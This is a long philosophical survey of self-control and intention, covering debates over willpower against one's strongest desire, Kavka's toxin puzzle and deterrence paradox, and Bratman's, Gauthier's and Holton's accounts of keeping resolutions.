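The man who emailed his friends on Wednesday was preparing for a temptation he would feel on Friday. It is harder to explain how someone can resist a desire when it is strongest. Sripada describes Sally, who is on a diet when a waiter brings the dessert cart to her table. If she most wants the key lime pie, she seems to have no stronger desire that could make her resist it, but if she most wants to keep to her diet, she doesn't need willpower. Psychologists face the same problem because they commonly assume that people need self-control when a short-term desire is temporarily the stronger one. *The Willpower Paradox* examines how someone can most want to eat chocolate while wanting to stop herself.

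Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith answer that resisting is not an intentional action. In their example, Frog and Toad most want to eat more cookies, but find themselves picturing the cookies as lumps of fat curdling in their stomachs. The thought weakens their desire. They don't need a stronger desire to summon the thought, because it comes from their nature or from a trained habit. Sripada accepts that such habits help people, but denies that they fully explain how people resist, because using willpower feels like actively doing something.

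He also cites brain-imaging studies in which people looked at disturbing pictures and tried to dampen their emotions only when cued. On the cued trials, activity in a network of prefrontal regions was associated with weaker emotional responses. This is good evidence that people can regulate their emotions deliberately, but the participants weren't resisting what they most wanted to do.

Mele agrees that resisting can be an intentional action. In his example, Ian is watching golf on television when he ought to be painting a shed, and he wants to keep watching more than he wants to paint. But he can tell himself to get up while he is still watching, so he only needs to want to give that order more than he wants to keep quiet. The order may then change what he most wants to do. Sripada objects that Ian's reasons for watching are also reasons to keep quiet, so Mele has to suppose that Ian isn't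 paying much attention to them. That seems backwards, since people usually exert willpower by taking more into account.

Sripada's other objection concerns Mike, who is afraid of dogs. While Mike is at dinner with his boss, a large Labrador walks up and paws at his legs for several minutes. His strongest desire throughout is to run away, but he stays on the sofa by willpower and never begins to leave. Sripada thinks Mele has to redescribe the case, perhaps by saying that Mike starts to flee and then stops himself. Mele replies that a person who wants to do something can still hold back before starting to do it, much as a driver about to turn left can stop when a dog runs out. If Mike succeeds, he becomes more strongly motivated to stay than to flee, though he may feel as frightened as before.

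Sripada explains how Mike could resist without any such shift by dividing the mind into two motivational systems. A deliberative system weighs reasons and produces judgements about what to do. An emotional system produces fears, cravings and similar urges, which often persist when the person judges that she shouldn't act on them. Only motives in the deliberative system count for or against using willpower. Mike's fear can make his effort harder or defeat it, but it doesn't influence whether he makes the effort.

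On this account, the weaker desire wins by setting off a process that suppresses the stronger one or stops it from leading to action. Sripada denies that this makes the weaker desire the stronger one all along. He compares it to a man who raises a heavy load by pressing the button on a forklift, where the lifting power belongs to the forklift and not to his desire. He also imagines Sally resisting the pie on Monday and giving in on Tuesday, when her desires are exactly as strong but someone has slipped her a pill that weakens her ability to regulate them. The pill example gives good reason to distinguish the strength of a desire from the power to control it, but it doesn't show that anyone has actually resisted a desire while it was still the strongest.

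Sripada takes an example from exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. Paul is so afraid of heights that he turned down his dream job because it meant taking a glass elevator to the office. During treatment he rates his distress at about 70 to 80 out of 100, and after a dozen sessions he climbs down a fire escape from the top of a 20-storey building, wearing a harness. Sripada thinks that Paul's strongest desire throughout is to get away from the edge. Mele points out that a dozen sessions have changed Paul a good deal, and that distress is not a measure of motivation. Even with those distress ratings, Paul's motivation to take the next step might be 51 and his motivation not to take it 49, if one could put numbers on them.

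*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* (2020) accepts that the mind contains several systems but denies that anyone can act against her strongest desire. It criticises Sripada for not explaining what determines which system prevails, and proposes a winner-takes-all rule based on computational models of decision-making. On this view, Sally can control a very strong desire for pie, but not one that is still her strongest when the contest ends. The philosopher Zina Ward, quoted in The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, worries more generally that a view that divides the mind "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on."

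Sripada's division also makes resolutions harder to explain. He thinks willpower always serves the person's judgement about what to do. If Ann's judgement shifts, her deliberative system no longer supports stopping at one, so his account doesn't explain why it would use willpower to keep her resolution. Holton's account can explain this because he thinks willpower serves the resolution itself.

An example from Mele also supports separating willpower from judgement. Young Bruce thinks it best not to join other Cub Scouts in breaking into a neighbour's house, but he has decided to do it, and he masters his fear and picks the lock. Mele suggests that a decision or intention might trigger self-control even when it conflicts with the person's judgement. If so, Ann's intention could help her just when her judgement fails.

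### Attention and control from the bottom up

Another approach explains self-control through attention, without a special faculty or a divided mind. Carruthers argues that an active intention directs attention and memory to whatever is relevant to carrying it out, and that this suppresses whatever competes with it. A student who remembers that she meant to study begins to wonder where she left the textbook, and the video game she wants to play tempts her less. Recalling an intention can also remind her that she values being steadfast, which makes her feel a desire to carry it out. On this view, the intention works partly through desire, but it also helps determine which desires she feels.

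But strong desires direct attention too. If the student most wants to play the game, it isn't obvious why her attention should go to the textbook. Carruthers says suppression works better as the prefrontal cortex matures, and that people control their emotions less well after a sleepless night. This helps explain why some people resist better than others, but it doesn't show whether people ever resist a desire that remains the strongest.

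Most of these accounts treat self-control as a *top-down* process, in which a person's goals and intentions regulate her impulses. In later work, Sripada (2020) describes it as made up of small mental actions that prevent emotions and cravings from taking effect. Koi objects that this leaves out some of the best methods of self-control. In the Stanford experiments on delayed rewards, some children waited by singing, playing or falling asleep, so they had little need to suppress anything. Sripada and his colleagues reply that their definition fits the ordinary idea of self-control. *Will-powered* (2022) supports them by arguing that planning ahead may seem to involve self-control only because people usually need willpower to carry out their plans. Koi thinks the ordinary idea is a poor guide for science because the metaphor of willpower has shaped it.

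Koi claims that self-control has to begin from the bottom up, with a process that the person doesn't choose. Before Ann can resist the second beer, she has to register that drinking it conflicts with her plan. Koi attributes this to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, working with a network that responds to unexpected or striking events. The same network lets a writer notice a fire alarm while concentrating on her work. People can deliberately look out for conflicts, but they can't choose what will then occur to them. If Ann accepts a refill without noticing while talking to a friend, she never struggled to resist it.

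This partly supports Kennett and Smith, though Koi doesn't conclude that all self-control is passive. People who define self-control as active can treat noticing the conflict as a precondition for it, and Koi accepts this as long as they grant that the process starts without a choice. Intention also has a role in the theory before any effort begins, because what a person is trying to do affects what she registers as a conflict. If Ann had not planned to stop at one, the refill would not have conflicted with anything. But noticing a conflict only gives her the chance to resist, and Koi adds that noticing conflicts too often can make people indecisive.

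### Shared control or subordination

If Holton's desire-and-belief account is right, Ann's intention is subordinate to her desires, because it can move her only if she wants to be resolute or thinks that one more beer would ruin her larger plan. On the winner-takes-all view, her strongest desire also decides what she does. Kennett and Smith accept this too, though they allow that good habits can change which desire is strongest. For Sripada, her craving is subordinate when willpower succeeds, but authority belongs to her judgement, and her intention has authority only while it agrees with that judgement.

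Intention and desire can both control what an agent does if Mele, Carruthers or Holton is right. For Mele, an intention can shift the balance of Ann's motivation before she acts, and for Carruthers, it can shape her attention and feelings. Holton goes further and holds that her resolution can prevail with only a weak desire supporting it. That would be the most impressive form of strength of will but also the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence that she still wanted the beer more when she refused it. Mele and Carruthers need only show that deciding changes what she is most strongly motivated to do.

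## Thought experiments in which desire limits what can be intended

Holton and Sripada ask how someone can keep to a decision she has already made. In other cases, a person seems unable even to make the decision, though she would gain enormously by making it. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) gives the best-known example.

Suppose a billionaire shows Ann a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will check for the intention. If she has it, the money will be in her account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before she is due to drink. She keeps the money whether or not she drinks, and she is free to change her mind.

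Ann would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, so fear of the toxin isn't what stops her. She can't form the intention tonight while planning to drop it tomorrow, because then she wouldn't really intend to drink. Kavka's contract also forbids her to hire a hitman who will kill her if she doesn't drink, to sign a deal that would give all her money to a political party she dislikes, or to have a hypnotist implant the intention. She can't persuade herself that drinking brings the money either, since nobody has received the offer before.

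Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning in seven steps. Applied to Ann, they are roughly these:

1. By tomorrow afternoon Ann will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that.
2. So she will have no good reason to drink it.
3. She will have a substantial reason not to drink it, because it would make her ill.
4. She knows all this tonight.
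5. A rational person can't intend to do something that she rightly believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. So, if Ann is rational, she can't intend tonight to drink the toxin.
7. So she can't win the money.

Kavka supports the fifth step with his view that an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting, such as the consequences the person hopes for. If an intention were instead a silent command to oneself, Ann could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. Evidence keeps people from believing whatever it would be useful to believe, and he thinks reasons for acting constrain intentions in a similar way. His conclusion is slightly weaker than the sixth step, since he says that the person either can't form the intention or would find it extremely difficult.

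### A threat that nobody should carry out

Kavka (1978) had found the same problem in nuclear deterrence five years earlier, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. It can't safely bluff, because leaks or spies would probably expose the bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. But intending to retaliate would very probably prevent an attack at least roughly as harmful as the retaliation.

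Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do. This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong, which philosophers have seldom argued for because they found it so obvious. He thinks the principle is usually reasonable because an intention normally matters only through the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention also has what he calls *autonomous effects*, which don't depend on anyone carrying it out, and the important one here is that the enemy doesn't attack.

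The nation's leaders may still be unable to form the intention to retaliate if they are morally good and rational. Leaders who don't treat the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive are not morally good, and leaders who do but are disposed to retaliate anyway are not rational. Vengeful leaders could form the intention easily, but good and rational leaders could only try to become vengeful, and so worse people, perhaps by entering a re-education programme. Kavka compares them to a lazy student who enrols at a fine college hoping that the other students' habits will rub off on him.

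Ann's reason for not drinking the toxin is her own comfort, while the leaders' reasons for not retaliating are moral. Her intention is also unconditional, whereas the nation intends to retaliate only if someone attacks it. The leaders will have to decide whether to retaliate only if their intention has failed to deter an attack. If Ann has the intention at midnight, she will have to decide the next afternoon whether to drink the toxin, with the money already in her account.

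### Reasons for having an intention

Pessimists can conclude from both cases that an agent who is moved only by the merits of acts can't intend an act that isn't worth doing, even when the intention is worth having. Ann's desire for the money gives her good reason to intend to drink the toxin, but it can't produce the intention, because nothing she wants will depend on her drinking. On this view, people can't form intentions independently of what they expect to want when the time comes to act.

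The philosophers Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah hold the stricter view that people can form an intention only by considering reasons for the act itself. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, thinks this goes too far and collects counterexamples from other writers. Someone torn between two options may pick one now so that she can stop deliberating and get on with important work. She may also choose the option she thinks she is more likely to stick to. In both cases, she decides partly because of the benefits of having an intention.

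Ann already does something like this when she picks one of two equally convenient library branches so that she can plan the rest of her evening. Being able to plan gives her a reason to decide, and being able to return her book at the branch she picks gives her a reason to go there. Drinking the toxin has no such benefit of its own. The pessimist's lesson therefore applies most clearly to a narrow range of cases, in which a person expects to gain nothing by the act and to lose something.

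### Gauthier's defence of following through

David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, holds that Ann will have a good reason to drink. He begins with a farmer whose crops will be ready next week, a week before his neighbour's. The neighbour will help him only if she expects him to help her in return, and she is good at detecting insincerity. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, doesn't care about his neighbour, and has no reputation to protect, so once she has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping her.

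If the farmer always does what will make his life go best from that moment on, he can't sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help her. They therefore harvest alone, and both do worse than if they had worked together. Gauthier thinks this shows that the farmer misunderstands rational deliberation. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, and its effects include the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends. A farmer who is willing to honour assurances can give them, so he gets help with his harvest.

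On this account, the farmer should normally do whatever will make his life go best from then on. But if he has committed himself to something, he should carry it out as long as he expects this to leave him better off than if he had never made the commitment. Ann is better off a million dollars richer and ill for a day than with neither the money nor the illness, so it is rational for her to drink the toxin. Because she can foresee this at midnight, she can form the intention. Edward McClennen, who defends resolute choice as a general rule, also thinks that she can win the prize. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticises both philosophers' views of how rationally forming an intention is connected to rationally acting on it.

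Gauthier supports his view by imagining that Ann could have herself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube ready to deliver the toxin. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, a miserable night would be well worth a million dollars. Simply deciding to drink would get her the same money with less trouble. But the couch takes away Ann's choice, so the example shows only that she would benefit from being unable to back out. Kavka could agree and still say that she should refuse the toxin if she is free to.

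Suppose it is two in the afternoon, the money is in Ann's account, and she can keep it even if she pours the toxin away. Levy considers the objection that intending to drink and then changing one's mind is better than either of the plans Gauthier compares. Gauthier answers that nobody can plan this, because planning to change one's mind is incompatible with having the intention. This is a good answer at midnight, when Ann is choosing a plan. But by the afternoon she is deciding only whether to drink, and the fact that she couldn't have planned to refuse doesn't show that she should now make herself ill.

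Levy argues that a rational plan can include an irrational act. Gauthier judges Ann's whole plan by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative plan, so Levy thinks he should judge the act of drinking by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) also presents a mathematical model that yields a supposedly optimal course Wapner considers irrational. Levy's demand for this comparison isn't decisive, because Gauthier denies that single acts have their own standard. He thinks an agent who follows such a standard defeats her own aim of making her life go as well as possible.

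### When Gauthier's threats fail

Gauthier's account works less well for threats. In another example, two farmers maintain a lane together, and one of them can use it only if its lower part is in good repair. His neighbour further along proposes to stop contributing, knowing that he will maintain that part anyway. He threatens to let it decay if she stops. If she ignores him and he carries out the threat, he will be worse off than if he had never committed himself, because he would rather maintain a usable lane alone than have a ruined one. Following through is therefore not rational. Since he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make the threat.

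This result was awkward for Gauthier because he had previously defended the rationality of deterrence. He had thought that if it was rational to issue a threat, it was rational to carry it out, provided that the situation was as the agent had expected. He now objects that when a threat fails, the agent learns that threatening was not the best thing to do. Ann learns nothing of the kind when the money arrives. Her plan has worked as she hoped, so on Gauthier's account she should still drink.

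Judging commitments by how they turn out also makes it harder to give risky assurances. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer rates his prospects at 5 if his neighbour doesn't help him. If she helps and he returns the favour, he has an 80 per cent chance of 8 and a 20 per cent chance of 0. His expected result is therefore 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so assuring her of his help looks worthwhile. But if he is unlucky, honouring the assurance will leave him with 0, less than the 5 he would have had without it.

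He can therefore sincerely offer to return his neighbour's help only if he is lucky. She would get 10 if he returned it and 0 if he didn't, so his offer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her. She can get 9 by not helping him, so she refuses. Gauthier's solution is that people can adopt general policies. If a policy of giving and honouring such assurances benefits the farmer overall, he can honour an assurance that turns out badly and still be better off than if he had never adopted the policy. Similarly, a firm can rationally retaliate, even at a loss, when a rival cuts its prices, if its policy of retaliating has brought it larger benefits.

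A rational agent can't sincerely make what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on her if she carried it out. However unlikely the threat is to fail, no policy could have brought benefits large enough to make up for that disaster. Gauthier sets morality aside, but for threats this extreme his conclusion is close to Kavka's. He also concedes that no account of rational deliberation can guarantee that an agent does as well as possible as judged from every moment of her life. This weakens his complaint that Kavka's view makes rationality self-defeating, because on his own view a rational agent sometimes can't form an intention that would save her from misfortune.

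### Bratman and benefits already received

Bratman denies that earlier benefits of having an intention give a person a reason to act on it later. Rudy-Hiller reports that Bratman lets people consider such benefits when they deliberate, but only if they expect that carrying out the intention will be rational. Bratman adds a condition about later regret, and Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, agrees that this appeal to regret gives a particularly compelling solution to the puzzle.

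On this view, Ann should pour the toxin away once she has been paid, because drinking it can't affect the money. But if she is rational and understands the offer, she will foresee this at midnight and won't be paid. If she does get the money, she must have been confused the night before or got around the rules, and a mistake at midnight gives her no reason to make herself ill in the afternoon. This seems more sensible than Gauthier's advice, but it means a rational person misses out on a million dollars that someone less rational might win.

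The farmer who is moving to Florida would also lose his neighbour's help if he had no other reason to return it. Most farmers would have one, since they would think it unfair to accept a day's work and give nothing back. An optimist who agrees with Bratman can therefore accept that people cannot form some useful intentions and still think that intentions work well in ordinary life, where people usually have some reason to do what they have planned.

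### Intending without a good reason to act

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, describes an agent, Ted, who could win the prize for intending to drink the toxin. A curse makes Ted drink every vial of toxin he comes across, and he controls only whether he drinks it intentionally. His intentions last until he carries them out, unless he has sufficient reason to give them up. Ted knows that he will drink the toxin tomorrow whatever he decides tonight. Intending to drink it will make him rich, and he will have no reason to drop the intention in the afternoon, because drinking unintentionally would make him just as ill.

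Ted can therefore intend to drink even though he expects to have no reason that would justify it. Mele concludes that ordinary people can't form the intention because they believe they won't even try to drink. Someone might object that Ted can only predict that he will drink, since he can't avoid it. Mele answers that whether Ted drinks intentionally is still up to him. Rudy-Hiller adds the more realistic case of Laura, who has Tourette syndrome and realises during a philosophy talk that she will start cursing within a minute. She decides to start at once, perhaps to feel more in control.

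Laura's case makes it plausible that people can intend to do what they would have done anyway. But she has a reason to curse now, so her case doesn't show that ordinary people can intend something without any justification. Ted's case is also a weaker objection to the numbered argument than it first appears. The fifth step is about acts that a person has a substantial reason not to do, and Ted has little reason not to drink intentionally, since he will be ill either way. Ann, by contrast, can avoid a day of pain by refusing to drink once she has been paid. Ted can win the money, but his case doesn't explain how Ann could.

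Rudy-Hiller thinks that Ted does have a reason to drink, though not one that justifies drinking. He distinguishes *normative reasons*, which justify an act, from *motivating reasons*, which explain why someone did it. For example, people may want to know the motive for a terrible crime without thinking it could justify the crime. He proposes that nobody can form an intention by deliberating if she believes she will have no motivating reason to act on it when the time comes. On this view, people can still intend to do something they think is bad, because they can have a motive for doing it.

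Ted's motive for drinking is that he has formed the intention and has no reason to give it up. A motivating reason usually consists of a desire and a belief, but Rudy-Hiller thinks that in this case the intention takes the place of the desire. He believes that ordinary people sometimes act in a similar way out of sheer wilfulness, doing something merely because they have decided to. If he is right, desire isn't always needed to move someone who has an intention. Holton also thinks this, and argues that a resolution can prevail with little support from desire.

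This doesn't help Ann much once she has the money. She has no desire that drinking would satisfy, and unlike Ted she has a good reason to give up her intention. She can foresee at midnight that she will have no motive to drink, so by Rudy-Hiller's principle she can't form the intention. Under the same principle, a more wilful person could win if she knows she will drink simply because she decided to. But explaining why she would drink doesn't show that drinking would be rational, and few optimists would want to recommend wilfulness as the way to reconcile intention with desire.

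### Rational agents and real people

Kavka can stipulate exactly what Ann knows and wants, so his puzzle is a good test of whether different views about rationality are compatible. Anyone who thinks that rational intentions depend on reasons for acting, and that money already received gives no such reason, has to accept that a rational person can fail to win an easy million dollars. The puzzle doesn't determine whether to accept this result or reject one of those views. As Levy points out, Gauthier's followers argue that Ann can intend to drink because drinking is rational, while their opponents argue that she can't, because drinking is irrational.

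It is harder to say what real people would do. Levy begins with the natural thought that someone could form almost any intention for a large enough reward. Rudy-Hiller, however, reports wide agreement that ordinary rational people would fail. These are judgements about an imagined case, and people may be wrong about what they could bring themselves to intend.

Real people also have motives that Kavka deliberately leaves out. He admits that promising oneself to drink the toxin might help someone who took pride in never breaking such promises. Rudy-Hiller imagines a woman whose parents shamed her whenever she broke a commitment, and who now feels almost unbearable guilt at the thought of dropping a plan without sufficient reason. Someone whose guilt about abandoning any plan was worse than a day's illness would have an ordinary reason to drink and could win the money fairly easily.

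Kavka thinks that few actual threats meet all the conditions of his paradox, because a defender can usually hope to deceive an attacker by bluffing. He suggests that the nuclear powers may be an exception, and that they may already intend to retaliate because they are partly corrupt. If so, they would not have to form the intention, but they would have to decide whether to reform. On Kavka's argument, reforming could be wrong if it made them lose the intention that was preventing a war.

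## Thought experiments in which temptation meets an earlier intention

Ann can't intend to drink the toxin because she foresees that she will have no reason to drink it once the money is hers. Before dinner, she can also foresee that after one beer she will prefer a second to her book. If that later preference determines what she ought to do then, her plan to stop at one beer seems to have the same defect as a plan to drink the toxin. But stopping at one seems sensible both to plan and to do.

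Bratman designed the dinner example to exclude the easy explanations. Ann feels no compulsion, and she learns nothing at dinner that she didn't expect. Suppose also that she can refuse the second beer, by willpower or some other means. It is still unclear why refusing would be rational when she now ranks it above the book.

### Following the present preference or the earlier plan

Bratman traces the difficulty to two principles. Under the *linking principle*, a person shouldn't form an intention if she believes that she ought rationally to give it up when the time comes to act. On the *standard view*, what is rational for her to do at that time depends on how she ranks her options then. In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) calls these Bratman's "troublemaking principles".

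Someone who accepts both follows a policy that Bratman calls *sophistication*. She plans only what she will prefer to do when the time comes. A sophisticated Ann therefore never plans to stop at one beer. Every evening she drinks the second and loses her reading, although before dinner and again afterwards she prefers having one beer and reading. She could still prevent this by keeping only one bottle in the house, but not merely by deciding to stop.

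The opposite policy keeps the linking principle and drops the standard view. Under this policy, an agent should carry out a plan if it was the best one to adopt and she has since learned nothing unexpected and hasn't changed her basic values. Bratman calls it "resolution", but Holton's name, *strong resolution*, avoids confusion with people's resolutions about beer or cigarettes. An agent who follows the policy stops at one beer. She also drinks the toxin, as Gauthier recommends, even though the money is already in her account.

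Bratman thinks strong resolution ignores "the basic fact that as agents we are temporally and causally located". Once Ann is holding the vial, she can affect only whether she will be ill. Holton compares an agent who follows this policy to a machine locked into its plan.

Bratman therefore wants a theory on which Ann refuses the beer and pours away the toxin. In both cases she expected everything that has happened and now prefers to abandon her plan, so the theory must rest on some other difference between them.

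### The no-regret condition

Bratman finds the difference in how Ann will look back on what she did. His *no-regret condition* has two parts:

- If she sticks to her intention, she will be glad of it at the end of the plan.
- If she abandons it, she will then wish she had stuck to it.

If an agent would later be glad to have kept to her intention and would regret having abandoned it, then, other things being equal, she should keep to it even though she now prefers not to. Ann's dinner plan meets this condition. If she stops at one beer, she will be glad to be reading an hour later, and if she doesn't, she will be unable to follow what she reads and will wish she had stopped. The toxin plan fails both parts. If Ann drank the toxin, she would be sorry to be ill for nothing, and if she poured it away, she would have nothing to regret. Since she can work this out at midnight, the linking principle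 rules out forming the intention.

Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, interprets Bratman as advising Ann to form the intention for the money and abandon it afterwards. Alberts objects that nobody can intend to do what she knows she won't do. That would be a good objection to such advice, but the linking principle already forbids following it. Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, reads Bratman as holding that Ann can't form the intention.

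It may still seem arbitrary that regret at ten o'clock should matter more than preference at eight. Bratman gives a fuller argument using a diner who has a policy of drinking one glass of wine so that he can work afterwards. Plans are useful only if they are fairly stable. Bratman thinks this supports a presumption in favour of following through, even when the diner reconsiders, provided he doesn't distrust the way he formed the policy. The presumption places the burden of proof on the case for drinking a second glass, but it doesn't add a reason to refuse it.

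A clear preference for something else would normally meet that burden, because people base their policies on their preferences. This is why Bratman warns against policy worship. But a planning agent normally identifies with how she will see matters later. If the diner knows he will soon regret following his present preference, Bratman thinks the preference can lose its usual authority, and the presumption then stands. On this account, the regret doesn't have to outweigh the pleasure of the wine.

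Bratman's other argument is about which attitudes represent where the diner stands. He thinks valuing something normally involves a policy of treating it as a reason when deliberating. Such policies connect a person's thought and action over time. The diner's preference for a second glass is only a commitment to give that glass more weight on this occasion, so his standing policy has a better claim to represent him. This argument seems to need a general policy. If Ann merely decides at six o'clock to have one beer tonight, her decision and her later preference are both about a single evening, so the case for keeping to her decision has to rest on the argument from regret.

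Even with a general policy, Ann can value a life of one-beer evenings above a life of two-beer evenings and still want a second beer tonight, since one exception hardly changes the pattern. Bratman accepts the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's warning that a general rule's usefulness doesn't settle what to do in a particular case once someone has raised the question. Chrisoula Andreou has examined whether Bratman's defence of sticking to a plan respects both this warning and the priority he usually gives to present evaluation. The defence works best when a single lapse has a bad effect that the person will notice, as when Ann would lose tonight's reading. A smoker might never much regret any one cigarette, so the no-regret condition helps him less.

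### Whether later regret should count

People can regret sensible choices and be content with foolish ones. Holton gives the example of Yuri, who has fallen in love with both Tonia and Lara. He vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with, but he keeps seeing both, so everyone stops trusting him. It would be rational for Yuri to commit to one of them and stick to it. But if he is naturally contented, he won't regret his choice whoever he ends up with, so the second part of the condition fails. If he is naturally discontented, he will regret it either way, so the first part fails.

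Yuri's case shows that a plan can be worth keeping without meeting the no-regret condition. Bratman can reply that anticipated regret is only one way a present preference can lose its authority. In later work he argues that switching between commitments weakens a person's self-government, which seems closer to what is wrong with Yuri's life. But he still defends a role for anticipated regret in *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014).

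Hinchman agrees with Bratman that looking back matters, but thinks Bratman should distinguish regret from disappointment. Suppose Ann refuses the second beer and the book turns out to be dull. She may be disappointed with her evening without thinking that she was wrong to rely on her plan. If she drank the toxin, she might be delighted with the million dollars and still feel like an idiot for having trusted her intention to drink. Hinchman calls this second feeling "trust-regret" and thinks it is the relevant one. To form an intention, Ann has to expect that she won't later regret having let it guide her.

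Hinchman also questions which later moment should count. Bratman takes the end of a plan to be the point after which the agent's attitude towards the action will no longer change. Hinchman imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents for the rest of her life. She still loves them, so she decides to spend a week showing them how much. She expects to regret that week permanently, but this doesn't stop her from forming the intention or make it less stable.

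Hinchman concludes that an intention is like a story told to a later self who can appreciate it, but the woman's future self in the cult can't appreciate hers. His *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) describes this as a "twice-future" perspective, from which a person looks back on how her intending and acting selves were related. Gold's *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control* (2013) also treats self-control as a relation within one person and models it on team reasoning.

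The cult example is a good objection to letting a person's final attitude decide the matter. But Hinchman's solution makes regret a less independent test. When the woman forms her intention, she decides which future self is a suitable audience, so her earlier self helps choose the judge of her later action. Ann at the table can still ask why the Ann of six o'clock should have that privilege, which is the question Hinchman set out to answer.

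Another objection is that the later preference may be the wiser one. Holton discusses Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who resolves to turn in Jim, a man escaping from slavery, and then can't go through with it. Holton thinks Huck plausibly shows weakness of will, but few readers would wish he had kept his resolution. If Huck expected to feel proud of turning Jim in and guilty about letting him go, his resolution would meet both parts of the no-regret condition. Bratman can answer that he is discussing only *instrumental rationality*, which is rationality relative to what the agent already values, and that criticising Huck's values is a separate matter. This is a fair reply, but it means that a terrible plan can pass Bratman's test.

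### Holton's defence of not reconsidering

Bratman's diner thinks about the second glass, sees that he prefers it and refuses it anyway. Holton instead explains how someone can avoid reaching that point. According to the summary of his 2004 article "Rational Resolve" in Holton's *Bibliography*, temptation leads people to revise their beliefs about what is best, and not necessarily irrationally. If Ann comes to believe that a second beer would be best, she can keep her resolution only by acting against her own judgement. Bales and Handfield (2021) think this problem threatens the normative force of resolutions in general, because judgement shift so often accompanies temptation, but they believe it has a simple solution.

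Holton's solution has two levels. The first concerns Ann's disposition not to reconsider her resolutions when she is tempted. This disposition may well be rational, because she judges better before dinner than with an empty glass in front of her. If so, then at the second level she can rationally act on it at the table, without checking again whether this particular resolution is worth keeping. She reconsiders neither what she will do nor what it would be best to do, though she would have decided in favour of the beer if she had.

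On this account, Ann is not akratic. An akratic person acts against a judgement she has actually made, whereas Ann is only disposed to judge in favour of the beer. Her latest actual judgement is the one she made before dinner, and she is acting on it. Similarly, someone who would get angry if he reread an old letter is not already angry. Holton uses the same distinction to doubt that Huck acts akratically, whatever Huck would have said if asked what he ought to do.

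This works only if Ann's judgement hasn't already shifted. It may be hard to tell whether someone gazing at the beer and thinking how good it would be has formed a new judgement or is only about to. If she has formed one, Holton's account can no longer explain why she should refuse, while Bratman's still can. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) addresses the harder case of someone who has resolved to give up smoking but now judges that he should smoke one last time. It proposes that he can rationally remain resolute by attending to his disagreement with his past judgement. Ann, for instance, knows that two hours ago she judged, with good knowledge of her evenings, that she should stop at one. But she needs some reason to trust that judgement more than her present one. Her reason is that she has been through many of these dinners and knows how they end.

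Refusing to think about a question can also look like evasion. A man in debt who leaves his bank statements unopened isn't being resolute. Holton can reply that the man is avoiding information he doesn't have, whereas Ann knew before dinner how attractive the second beer would look and took this into account, so she will learn nothing by considering it again. This is a good defence of Ann, but it wouldn't excuse her from thinking again if something unexpected happened.

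Hinchman thinks Holton's defence would justify too much. Holton imagines a perverse god who gives the necessities of life only to people who intend to endure suffering later, when it will be pointless. In such a world, parents would do well to raise their children not to reconsider these intentions. Holton argues that people raised this way could expect to follow through, and so could form the intentions and get what they needed. Hinchman objects that once they had the goods, they would still see that they had nothing to gain by suffering. They would feel like idiots afterwards, and because they could foresee this, they couldn't form the intention.

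Holton might answer that people with the right upbringing wouldn't stop to reconsider. That is harder to believe of them than of Ann, because if Ann reconsiders, she risks losing an evening she wants, while they would only spare themselves some pain. The charge of evasion is therefore much stronger against someone who goes through with pointless suffering than against someone who declines a beer.

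Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, treat resolve, the capacity to steadfastly maintain one's intentions, as a rational capacity in its own right. They can therefore say that Ann fails rationally if she gives in to temptation after her judgement has shifted, even though she does what she then thinks best. They suggest two explanations of why the capacity matters, one based on Holton's work and one that doesn't appeal to consequences.

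### What a resolution consists of

On Holton's account, a resolution has to prevent reconsideration, and an ordinary intention may not be firm enough to do that. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes a resolution as a pair of intentions. Ann, for example, intends to stop at one beer, and she also intends not to let that intention be deflected. The second intention is supposed to entrench the first without giving her any new reason to stop.

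Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that the second intention is no safer than the first. Her argument assumes that temptation works by making it seem that there is a reason to do the tempting thing, and that a reason for an end carries over to whatever is necessary for achieving it rationally. Applied to Ann, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Ann seems to have a reason to drink a second beer.
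2. So she seems to have an equally strong reason to intend to drink it.
3. So she seems to have an equally strong reason to reconsider her intention to stop at one.
4. So she seems to have an equally strong reason to reconsider her intention not to reconsider.

Liberman proposes that a resolution is instead an intention combined with a *desire* not to reconsider it. Intentions are subject to a rational requirement to avoid akrasia, so Ann can't rationally keep one that she judges she ought to drop. This requirement doesn't apply to desires, so she can go on wanting to leave the matter closed even if it seems to her that she should reopen it. Liberman adds that desires vary in strength, which would explain why some resolutions are firmer than others. Someone who cares a lot about drinking nothing at a party will probably hold out even if the beer is excellent.

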